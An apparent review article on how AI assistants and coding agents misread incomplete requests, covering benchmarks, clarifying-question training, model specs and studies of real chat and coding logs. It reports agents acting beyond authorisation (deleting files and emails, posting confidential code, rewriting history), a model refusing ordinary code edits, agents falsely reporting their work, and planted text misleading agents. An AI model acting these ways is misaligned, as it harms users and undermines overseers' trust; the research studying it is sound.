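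GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates on the complete tasks, but they dropped to fourth and fifth of the five models on the reduced ones. The agents never got replies to their questions, which could have penalised models that ask. To check, Huang and colleagues gave each run that asked a question the score the same system had earned on the complete task, and the order of the models didn't change. A developer who chooses a model by its score on complete tasks may therefore pick one that handles incomplete requests poorly.

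### Vague wording and missing words

When a request omits information, the gap can be obvious or hidden by vague wording. In one of Pu and colleagues' office tasks, the user wants the header cells of a spreadsheet in sky blue and gives the exact colour code. One reduced version tells the agent to change the background colour without naming one. Another asks for "a specific shade of blue".

Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of the office tasks when details were deleted, but on 19.2% when vague phrases replaced them, even though a phrase like "a specific shade of blue" contains slightly more information than nothing. Pu and colleagues explain that words such as "the file" lead the agent to guess confidently, while a missing detail may make it notice that it needs to ask. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they tested only one model and don't report how often it asked in each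 version.

Huang and colleagues found the reverse. Agents did worse when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, whether it concerned goals, context or rules. But their ambiguous versions tend to keep more of the original meaning. In one task, the user wants to know how many lines a file has. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of the file, which at least specifies the kind of output. The version with missing information names the file but doesn't say what to produce.

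Pu and colleagues' estimates of the possible gains from asking questions support their explanation. If every agent that asked had received the full information, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 25.0% to 31.6% when it was ambiguous. The first gain is possible only if agents asked in at least 24% of the runs with no goal. An ambiguous goal narrows the options, so it does less harm than a missing one when the agent has to guess, but it can do more harm when somebody is available to answer.

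### Acting beyond the user's permission

A misread request is more serious when the agent does something the user never allowed. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 286 tasks to four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

Misreading is only one reason agents go too far. Zhang and colleagues describe 14 kinds of pressure that can lead an agent to do so. Only two are unclear requests, either an instruction with no clear limit or a phrase with two plausible readings. Others include an outdated instruction in the agent's memory and a shortcut that is easier than the permitted route. In 118 of the tasks, a third party has planted text meant to mislead the agent. Zhang and colleagues don't give separate rates for the 14 pressures, so the share due to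 unclear requests is unknown.

In their opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. This isn't strictly a misreading, because the word "suggest" was clear enough. In another case, a user lets the agent consult a programming forum about an error, and it posts the user's confidential code there. That is closer to a misreading, because people do consult forums by posting on them, though few would think the permission covered confidential code.

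More reasoning made no overall difference. The rate was 19.3% with reasoning effort set low and 19.1% with it set high. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, and the rest in 21.6%. Asking may not explain the difference, because the runs may have differed in other ways. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked something and overstepped, it asked only after it had already done what it wasn't allowed to do, so asking could not have prevented it.

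### How often models ask

These experiments produced very different rates of asking, partly because they gave models different opportunities to ask.

| Experiment | Situation | Share of runs with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie | Ambiguous quiz questions, older models | About 5% at most |
| Sadi and colleagues | Quiz questions without their subject | 32% to 36%, including refusals |
| *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* | Research questions without any key details | 0% to 18% |
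| Pu and colleagues | Tasks with one or two gaps and a tool for asking | 0% to 97% |
| Huang and colleagues | Tasks with an unclear goal, context or rules | 9% to 27%, by harness |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tasks with various pressures and a user who replies | 8% to 46%, by model |

Giving an agent a tool for asking questions probably makes it ask more often, because the tool implies that somebody is there to answer. Models don't always ask for clarification most often when the omission is most obvious. A quiz question about "this chief" is plainly missing information, but the models still guessed on most questions of that kind.

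A higher rate isn't always better, since a question is worth asking only if wrong guesses would, on average, cause more trouble than asking. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate in the table and the most unnecessary questions. The low rates are more worrying where success also fell sharply, as it did for the research agents.

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence on what causes the differences, because they ran every model in every harness. In three harnesses, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with reduced requests. In the fourth, NullClaw, the same five models asked in 26.6%. The harness affected the rate more than the model did, so a rate measured in one product may not hold for the same model in another.

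## Experiments that instruct or train models to ask

Besides changing the harness, researchers have changed a model's instructions or its training reward to see whether it asks more questions and succeeds more often.

If a model asks useful questions when instructed to, it was already able to ask them, because an instruction doesn't change its parameters. If it starts asking after its parameters are trained with a new reward, then training can reduce guessing, but this doesn't establish whether earlier training caused the guessing. Comparing two training runs that differ only in how responses are scored gives better evidence about the cause.

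### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should handle unclear requests. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models which take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

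The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases the user didn't anticipate, and that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes the decision away from the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes this passage along with OpenAI's example of someone who wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. If a question is ambiguous, the model should cover the different readings where it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative.

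The revision also has a section on context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises it as saying that the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

Anthropic's rules are similar. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to attend to standards the user hasn't stated. They pay more attention to the drawbacks of asking questions during a long task. Claude should look for a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. They think pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. This is close to the rule of comparing the expected harm of a wrong guess with the burden of asking, although neither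 company gives numbers.

Without numbers, a lot depends on the examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The bill example has an obvious answer because changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud. "Send the report to the team" is harder because guessing usually works.

Mowshowitz also regrets a change in how OpenAI classifies risks. OpenAI (2025) had listed misunderstanding a task separately from making errors in carrying it out. Its example of misunderstanding was an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The new classification puts both under failures that originate with the model, although they need different remedies. Asking a question might prevent the desktop files from being deleted, but it wouldn't help an assistant that understood the request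 and then made a mistake with the delete command.

A written rule to ask clarifying questions doesn't guarantee that a model will ask them. KIberblick reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The 2025 version of the Spec already called for clarifying questions where appropriate, but GPT-5.4 seldom asked any, even about research questions with every important detail removed.

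Following instructions more strictly can also cause misreadings. In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 read some files and then declined to edit them, citing an instruction not to augment the code. rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a personal blog post, attributes the refusals to three loosely worded sentences that Anthropic adds whenever the agent reads a file, combined with the model's more literal reading of instructions. If so, the model followed the reminder's wording but missed its purpose, since a coding agent is meant to edit code.

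### Stating the limits of a task

The simplest intervention is to put the missing information into the request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with benign requests that left the agent to work out the limits of the task. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a directory that contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live database. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

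Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each prompt, identical except that one contained a passage called "Scope of consent", which stated what the agent was allowed to do. They ran 76 pairs in Claude Code with three models and counted the runs in which the agent did something the user hadn't authorised.

| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with the passage | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
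| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Only the passage changed, so the missing information very likely caused the difference. The size of the effect is much less certain. Qu and colleagues chose these 76 scenarios by hand, and in a larger set that also varied the wording, the files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. When they repeated the experiment with another random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 6.6% of the runs without the passage, compared with 21.1% the first time.

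*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found a larger effect with three coding products. Each product repeated 128 requests with a statement of scope added. Each had made changes outside the scope in between 13 and 54 tasks in the original runs, but made none in the new runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often left tasks unfinished after the system blocked its attempts to write to memory files.

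These agents were able to respect a limit once they knew it, but whoever states the limits has to know in advance which ones matter. Requests mostly go wrong when nobody has thought of the danger, so nobody writes an instruction such as "don't touch the old settings file."

An agent that stops to check can help even without this foresight. Qu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 on the 500 scenarios in the larger set. It overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks disabled, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Averaged over the models, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks (74.8% against 69.9%). Checking may therefore do little to reduce task completion, though the comparison favours OpenHands because its figures leave out runs that timed out.

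### Telling a model to ask

Prompts can also change how often a model asks, as Pu and colleagues found when they described the user as available or busy. Getting a model to ask only when it should is harder. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents bug reports with details missing and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged them to ask. Without encouragement, the models mostly went ahead without asking. When they did ask, they got useful information and fixed more bugs. But even with encouragement, most were poor at telling incomplete reports from complete ones. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 84% of the time.

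If most requests are clear, a modest rate of needless questions can cancel the benefit of asking about the unclear ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests are as unclear as the manager's request for slides, where guessing wastes 6 minutes on average and a question takes 2. Suppose also that the model always guesses the other 90 correctly.

| When the model asks | Questions per 100 requests | Minutes lost |
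|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 60 |
| On 80% of unclear requests and 20% of clear ones | 26 | 64 |
| On unclear requests only | 10 | 20 |
| Always | 100 | 200 |

In the second row, 18 of the 26 questions are unnecessary, and the user is slightly worse off than with a model that never asks. A prompt like this would still be worthwhile if mistakes did more harm or unclear requests were more common. That is a reason to encourage questions in tasks such as deleting files or emailing clients, rather than in every conversation.

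### Scoring a response by the conversation that follows

Preference training usually compares responses as they stand, so a clarifying question is judged directly against a complete answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this makes models guess, and changed when responses are scored.

The researchers used factual questions for which annotators had listed several readings and the correct answer to each. For "Who played Annie?", the model first produces several possible responses, such as the name of the actress in the 1982 film or the question "Which film do you mean?". Another language model then plays a user who has one film in mind and replies to the question. The first model gives its final answer, and the researchers compare it with the correct answer for that film. They repeat this for each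 film.

In simplified form, if the request has $K$ readings, the score of a first response $r$ is

$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{quality of the final answer for a user who means reading } k$$

Naming the 1982 actress satisfies one of the three users and scores about 0.33. Asking which film the user means scores 1 if the model then answers all three users correctly. The question is therefore preferred, and training makes responses like it more likely.

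The baseline model learned from the usual kind of preferences, based only on the conversation up to and including the response. Scoring responses by the conversation that followed raised F1, a measure of how well the answers matched those for the question's different readings, by 5%. In a second experiment, the models also had to decide whether a question needed clarification, and the method made those decisions 3% more accurate.

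These gains are small, but the two kinds of model differed mainly in how the researchers scored responses, which is close to the comparison missing from Shaikh and colleagues' study of preference training. The result supports the view that ordinary preference labels encourage guessing, but it doesn't show that they account for most of it. The models were also small, and the possible interpretations of each question came from a list, whereas someone who asks an assistant for help with a business plan may have a goal that nobody has listed.

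### Rewarding the whole exchange

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to longer tasks in *CollabLLM*. Their simulated user has a goal, such as a particular article, and starts with a vague request. For each response the model might give, the method simulates several turns of the conversation that could follow and estimates the average reward:

$$R(\text{response}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{task result} - \text{length penalty} + \text{interactivity}\right]$$

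The task result measures how close the finished work is to the user's goal. The penalty grows with the length of the conversation, which discourages needless questions. A judge model scores how well the assistant engages with the user. A question early in the conversation can therefore earn a high reward if it leads to a better article, even though the question adds no text to the article.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on simulated conversations about writing, coding and mathematics. They compared it with the original model and with the same model prompted to be more proactive. On average, the trained model scored 18.5% higher than these baselines on task performance and 46.3% higher on interactivity. The interactivity gain is less impressive than it looks, because interactivity was rated by a judge model both in training, where high ratings were rewarded, and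 in the evaluation.

A study with 201 people is more persuasive. They worked on writing tasks with one of the assistants, and the trained model increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced their time by 10.4%. The questions evidently saved more time than they took, at least for writing.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), by Sun, Zhou and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools. The method rewards an agent for completing its task, asking questions that take the user little effort to answer, and following the user's preferences about how to communicate, which varied across the simulated users. On software and research tasks, the trained agents scored 21.6 points higher than GPT-5 on average. This gap overstates how much better the agents became at resolving unclear requests, because the average covers all three goals and GPT-5 had no training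 on these rewards. Penalizing hard questions is still a useful addition, since users don't always know the answer.

### Simulated users and unfamiliar ambiguities

All three training methods depend on a language model that plays the user. Such a model can write realistic requests. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* used GPT-5.4 mini to remove details from scientists' final queries, then tested whether GPT-4o could tell the results apart from the scientists' own first attempts. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, though a stronger model might have told them apart more often.

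Realistic replies are harder, because a person may ignore the question, answer half of it or change their mind. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the users' side of real chats so that it would behave more like a person. When this model replaced an ordinary assistant model as the simulated user, GPT-4o's success on coding and mathematics tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. An assistant trained with very cooperative users may therefore learn to rely on fuller answers than people will give. The people in the CollabLLM study did benefit, so the skill doesn't depend entirely on the simulation.

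A trained model may also have learned to ask only about the kinds of ambiguity it practised on, which would be a gap in its examples of when to ask. Wu and colleagues tested for this with Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions about short passages that was not used in training. Their model asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original Llama model. But it answered only about 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

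The training to ask did carry over to a new kind of task, but partly by making the model readier to ask in general. With the amounts of time in the slides example, the trained model would waste less of the user's time than the original only if more than about a fifth of requests were ambiguous. It also still failed to ask about nearly half of the ambiguous questions.

Training on more varied examples of incomplete requests should help. But nobody can list every way a request might be incomplete, so a model will still have to recognise some that its training didn't cover.

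### Memory and personal context

An assistant can store the answer to a question so it doesn't have to ask again. If the manager once explained that "the team" means the four direct reports, the assistant can use that definition next time. Microsoft recommends asking for preferences early, before the system has any history with the user. Asking a 2-minute question once, instead of for each of twenty requests, saves 38 minutes.

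Stored information can be wrong or out of date, though, and then it keeps the assistant from noticing that it needs to ask, just as a coverage gap does. If the manager has since started a project with a client, an assistant relying on past emails may be too sure that "the team" still means the direct reports.

OpenAI's new rules on context address several such errors. Under these rules, KIberblick reports, a model shouldn't turn a single request into a lasting preference unless the user says so, and should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. If the manager has sent two documents to the direct reports and now writes "send it to everyone on the project", the model should follow that instruction, not the earlier pattern.

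Another error is to use correct information in the wrong place. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has told the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The message must not reveal the pregnancy, a mistake that only an assistant with memory could make.

As a simple form of memory, coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. *Your Agent Trusts a Stale CLAUDE.md Over Your Code* (Brown, 2026) describes an experiment by Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu on what happens when that file is out of date. They built 40 small projects in which the file called for one convention and the code used another. For instance, the file might call for reporting progress with print statements after the team had switched to a logging system. Claude Code followed the old file in 86.4% of its choices, and Codex in 93.9%.

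Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but then wrote code to match the file anyway. In one reply, it described parts of the project that "still use logging", as if the code had not yet been updated to match the file. That reading could have been right, since a team that had just decided to switch to print statements would have the same file and the same code. The agents ran unattended, so they had nobody to ask, but the project's history might have shown whether the file or the code was newer.

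Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the old file, and in 17 of those the project's own tests then failed. The median rewrite removed 198 lines from 9 files.

Brown traces the preference for the file to training that ranks instructions above anything an agent reads while using its tools. This ranking stops hidden commands in a web page from taking control of the agent, but it also means that one forgotten line in the file can outweigh all the code in the project. Reversing the ranking would remove that protection, so a safer remedy is for the agent to leave working code alone and ask the team which convention is current.

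## Records of real use from chat assistants and coding agents

Only records of ordinary use can show how often models make mistakes because of details that users themselves left out, rather than details an experimenter removed. Several groups have studied such records on a large scale, using language models to read most of the conversations because there were too many for people to read.

### Chats in which the user left something out

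Shao and colleagues analysed the largest set, 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from two weeks in April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Anthropic had a model answer them for each conversation, and the researchers received totals for groups of similar conversations. To protect users' privacy, they never saw the conversations.

The model labeled 49.7% of the conversations as having friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, and then classified the main cause. The last column of the table shows each share multiplied by 49.7%.

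| Main cause of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user left something out and the model misread the request | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| The model lacked the ability | 28.5% | 14.2% |
| The user left something out | 18.8% | 9.3% |
| The model invented facts | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| Other | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Something the user left out therefore contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations. That is higher than the rate of misreading because friction includes clarification loops, so a conversation could count if the user forgot a detail and Claude asked for it. The 21% in the first row is a better estimate of how often Claude misread an incomplete request.

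In the table, misreadings of complete requests could account for at most 1.8% of the conversations with friction, which seems too low. Once a model has misread a request, it is easy to think of a detail that would have prevented the mistake, so the labelling model may have attributed too many mistakes to missing details. Its instructions also gave "underspecified prompt" as the first example of a user-side cause.

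Most omissions did no harm. The model also rated how specific each user's requests were on a six-point scale. The most common score was 2, which meant the requests gave a general direction and some context but little precision. Even so, half of the conversations had no friction. People were more careful when more was at stake. Average specificity was 21% higher for the most serious tasks than for the most trivial ones, and the average conversation was 12.4 turns long rather than 6.5.

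### Failures that users don't mention

The manager may well end the conversation with "thanks" if they never find out that the assistant sent the client a rough draft. This is an *invisible failure*, in which a response doesn't meet the user's need and the user gives no sign of it.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looked for such cases in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that 63% of the conversations contained a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12% the user reacted, and 9% had failures of both kinds.

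The category closest to misreading is the *silent mismatch*, in which the model's answer serves a goal the user didn't have but is plausible enough to go unnoticed. Silent mismatches occurred in more conversations than the 7,632 that had only visible failures, which means more than 7.6% of all conversations and more than 12% of those with a failure. They were especially characteristic of creative writing, where a competent story may not be the one the user had in mind.

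The 79% partly reflects how people used the service. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. The most common category, the "walkaway", is also doubtful. It covers conversations that end with the user's problem apparently unsolved, but people also stop writing once they have what they need, and it's often unclear from the transcript which happened.

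In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a model to rate users' skill with AI in about 21,000 WildChat conversations from up to July 2025. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled, partly because the more skilled users attempted harder tasks.

For the most skilled users, 22.1% of failures were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least skilled. In every 100 conversations, the most skilled users had about 14 with an invisible failure and 38 with a visible one, while the least skilled had about 21 with an invisible failure and 3 with a visible one. A company that counted only complaints would conclude that its product failed the most skilled users 13 times as often as the least skilled.

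This comparison is partly circular because the model rated people as skilled for behaviour, such as questioning and refining answers, that also makes failures visible.

### Unclear questions and invented answers

An unclear question might also make a model more likely to invent facts. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a link between unclear wording and invented facts in 369,837 questions. They describe these as real-world queries, but they come from 13 benchmarks, including TriviaQA and a set of school science exams, so the study can't show how often people ask unclear questions in ordinary use.

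GPT-4o wrote six paraphrases of each question and answered them. Watson and colleagues called a question safe if all six answers were right, borderline if one to three were wrong, and risky if four or more were wrong. A model also labelled each question for 17 features of its language. Lack of specificity was the feature most strongly linked to more wrong answers, with an odds ratio of 2.38. If 20% of specific questions were risky, that odds ratio would mean about 37% of otherwise similar unspecific questions were risky.

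*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found no such increase in its experiment on research agents, whose citations were about as reliable when details were missing. The two results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Watson and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it didn't match the benchmark's answer well enough. Suppose the question is "Who played Annie?" and the benchmark's answer is the actress from the 1982 film. A model that correctly names the actress from the 1999 film has invented nothing, but this method would count its answer as a hallucination. The experiment on research agents checked only citations, which can be reliable even when the report is on the wrong subject.

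The research agents could also search, whereas GPT-4o had to answer from memory unless the benchmark supplied a passage. An agent that settles on the wrong subject will usually find real sources about that subject.

Watson and colleagues didn't pair each unspecific question with a complete version of the same question, so the unspecific ones may have been harder for other reasons. The odds ratio of 2.38 isn't adjusted for which benchmark a question came from, although the association remained when the researchers left out each benchmark in turn. They claim only a correlation, not that vagueness causes hallucination.

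### Misreadings in coding sessions

Logs from coding agents often contain more evidence than chat transcripts, because they record what the agent did to the files as well as what it wrote. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code from 1,639 public code repositories. The sessions took place between September 2024 and April 2026.

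GPT-5.4 searched each session for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second check discarded almost half of the 29,896 cases it found, mostly because the quoted messages didn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 then sorted the remaining 16,118 episodes by what had gone wrong. An episode could belong to more than one category.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
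|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| It gave a false account of its own work | 22.58% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| It misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.56% |
| It went beyond the task | 10.20% |
| It ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% |

GPT-5.4 attributed 44.10% of the misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes, to an underspecified instruction. In one such episode, a developer asked for pagination and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The developer wanted separate pages with buttons to move between them.

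These shares correspond to about one misreading for every five sessions, and about one misreading caused by an underspecified instruction for every eleven. Some sessions had several misreadings, so the proportion of sessions affected is lower.

Broken constraints were more common than misreadings. In 73.68% of those cases, the agent had received a clear instruction and failed to follow it, so a clarifying question wouldn't have helped. Sometimes asking was itself the violation, as when a developer had told the agent to stop requesting confirmation and it kept doing so.

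The gap between the two categories may be smaller than it looks. Tang and colleagues point out that developers naturally object when a constraint is broken, but may deal with other problems without comment. A developer who realises that a request was vague may send a better one, and if the new request doesn't include a correction, the misreading won't be counted.

Underspecified instructions contributed to 17.65% of episodes when developers worked with the agent inside a code editor, and to 11.15% when they gave it work from a command line. Broken constraints were more common at the command line, at 49.49% of episodes compared with 32.26% in the editor. Command-line users tend to delegate larger tasks, which give an agent more opportunities to lose track of an instruction.

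*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) followed developers who chose to publish logs of their work with coding agents. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns. Developers interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, and they pushed back against its work in their next message after 45.7% of turns.

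In one session, the developer asked the agent to update a README file, the introductory document of a software project. The agent started running installation commands. The developer stopped it and sent the same request again, word for word.

Pushback is a much broader category than misreading. It includes changes of mind and reports that the code doesn't work. The labelling instructions list "actually, let's do X instead" as an example of a correction, although the agent may have understood the original request.

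### What the errors cost and who repaired them

Tang and colleagues found that in 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a program that had worked before. Only 11 episodes out of 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that the developer hadn't yet saved to it. In most of the 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do, so they are poor examples of misreading.

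The 90.50% figure is less certain than it looks. Two researchers checked 100 episodes, and GPT-5.4's severity label matched their agreed label in only 64% of them. If the model put about 90% of those episodes in the effort-and-trust category, as it did overall, the researchers put at most about 74% there. They may have judged the rest more serious, less serious or impossible to assess.

Public logs probably also leave out some of the worst cases. Baumann and colleagues' data exclude sessions in which the developer discarded all of the agent's work, because the logging tool records a session only when the developer commits code (saves it to the project's history).

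Tang and colleagues could see from the logs how an episode was resolved in only 9.33% of cases. The agent fixed the problem after an objection in 91.49% of these, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. But the researchers found episodes by searching for objections, so they would have missed most cases in which an agent caught its own mistake before the developer did.

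Shao and colleagues had the model judge whether friction in Claude.ai chats was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, better understanding or improved output. Users directly repaired the problem, for example by supplying missing material or correcting the answer, in 49.7% of the conversations with friction, and 61.8% of those conversations were productive. When users asked the model a question to find out where the misunderstanding lay, 67.1% of the conversations were productive.

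Conversations were most often productive when users responded in one of three more specific ways. The rate was 81.5% when they challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3% when they asked for something simpler and 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Rewording the same request worked less well, which makes sense if the original lacked a necessary detail that the new wording didn't add.

These comparisons don't prove that one response works better than another, because someone who can correct a factual error already knows something about the subject and might have done well with any approach. Friction in half of all conversations also doesn't mean that half of them failed, since direct repairs alone led to productive outcomes in about 31% of the conversations with friction.

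Developers often intervene before a misreading has done any damage. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it changes any files. That step accounted for only 0.1% of the agents' actions in Baumann and colleagues' data, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. A plan shows the developer how the agent has understood the request while a misreading is still easy to correct.

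Baumann and colleagues also found that 59.4% of the agents' code survived into the version that developers committed. People had deleted most of the rest. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the code didn't reappear in any form.

Code survival is a poor measure of whether the agent understood the request. A developer may discard good code after a change of plan, or keep code that does the wrong thing because nobody has noticed. When the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, which could mean that the agent did better work or that the developer checked it less closely.

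### Whether misreadings are becoming rarer

Potts and Sudhof tested whether their findings applied only to old models. They gave the prompts from 2,000 single-message WildChat conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The original ChatGPT answers failed 41.7% of the time, while the newer models' answers failed less than 10% of the time.

Some signals related to misreading also declined. The share of replies that went ahead without a needed clarification fell from 39.5% for the original answers to 21.7% for Sonnet 4.6, and silent assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%. But Sonnet delivered more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of its replies, up from 17.2%.

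The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the test probably makes the newer models look better than they are. Opus 4.6 was the judge, and it is likely to miss errors that it would make itself, including in its own answers. Errors in the original answers, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, were much easier for it to find. The prompts were also old, and people have since started giving AI systems harder tasks.

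The 41.7% is well below the 63% in the full set, and the absence of longer conversations can't plausibly explain the whole difference. If 41.7% of all single-message conversations had failed, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail for the total to reach 63%. The model may have judged the two sets somewhat differently, so the comparison between old and new models is more reliable than either rate on its own.

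Coding agents improved as well. In Tang and colleagues' data, the number of episodes per turn fell by about 0.12 between February 2025 and April 2026, according to the fitted trend. Some of this fall reflects a shift towards command-line sessions, which averaged 0.051 episodes per turn, compared with 0.132 in editors. Even a complete switch from editors to the command line would explain only about 0.08 of the fall.

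The share of episodes that involved misreading showed no significant trend in either setting, so misreadings seem to have become rarer at about the same pace as errors in general. Broken constraints and false reports of success made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which is easy to test, more than following a developer's instructions.

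By contrast, the rates of pushback and of questions from the agent in Baumann and colleagues' data both stayed roughly level from January to September 2026. Developers delegated more over the same period, with the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rising from under 20% in February to over 50%. A steady rate of pushback on more ambitious work could still mean that the agents had improved.

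The share of surviving code rose from 44.3% in the April release of the data to 59.4% in September. The number of repositories more than tripled between the two releases and the mix of agents changed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Why the rates differ

The studies' main figures measure quite different things.

| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Friction to which an omission by the user contributed | 30% of conversations |
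| Shao and colleagues | An omission followed by a misreading | 21% of conversations |
| Potts and Sudhof | Silent mismatches | More than 7.6% of conversations |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreadings that drew an objection | 21 per 100 sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | Those caused by an underspecified instruction | 9 per 100 sessions |
| Baumann and colleagues | Pushback of any kind | 46% of prompts |

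One reason for the spread is the unit of measurement. If a model misreads 3% of messages, independently of each other, it will misread at least one message in about 26% of ten-message conversations. Misreadings as a share of all failures also depend on how common other kinds of failure are. That share would rise if agents made fewer coding errors, even if they understood requests no better.

The studies also detect different kinds of error. Tang and colleagues counted an error only if the developer objected, so they missed every misreading that went unnoticed. A silent mismatch is by definition one that the user didn't point out. The rates for the two kinds therefore can't be used to check each other, and adding them would make little sense because they come from different products and years.

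Studies of similar data can report very different rates because they define what they count differently. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 41% of turns in the first release of SWE-chat. More than two thirds of Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions came from that release, but across all their command-line sessions they found about 5 episodes of breakdown per 100 turns, an eighth as many. Their method counts several complaints about one problem as a single episode, requires quoted evidence and leaves out doubtful cases. Because it looks for breakdowns, a developer's change of mind shouldn't count.

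### How reliable the labels are

None of these studies asked users what they meant, though only the users know. The researchers instead used a model to infer it from the text, and they tested those inferences with varying care.

Shao and colleagues tuned the instructions for each of their measures on ten WildChat conversations. The labelling model agreed with the human labels 56% of the time at first, and the team revised the instructions until it agreed on all ten. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the team had adjusted the instructions to fit those same conversations. Even with ten new conversations, a model that is right only 74% of the time would get them all right about one time in twenty. The researchers couldn't check any labels against the Claude conversations.

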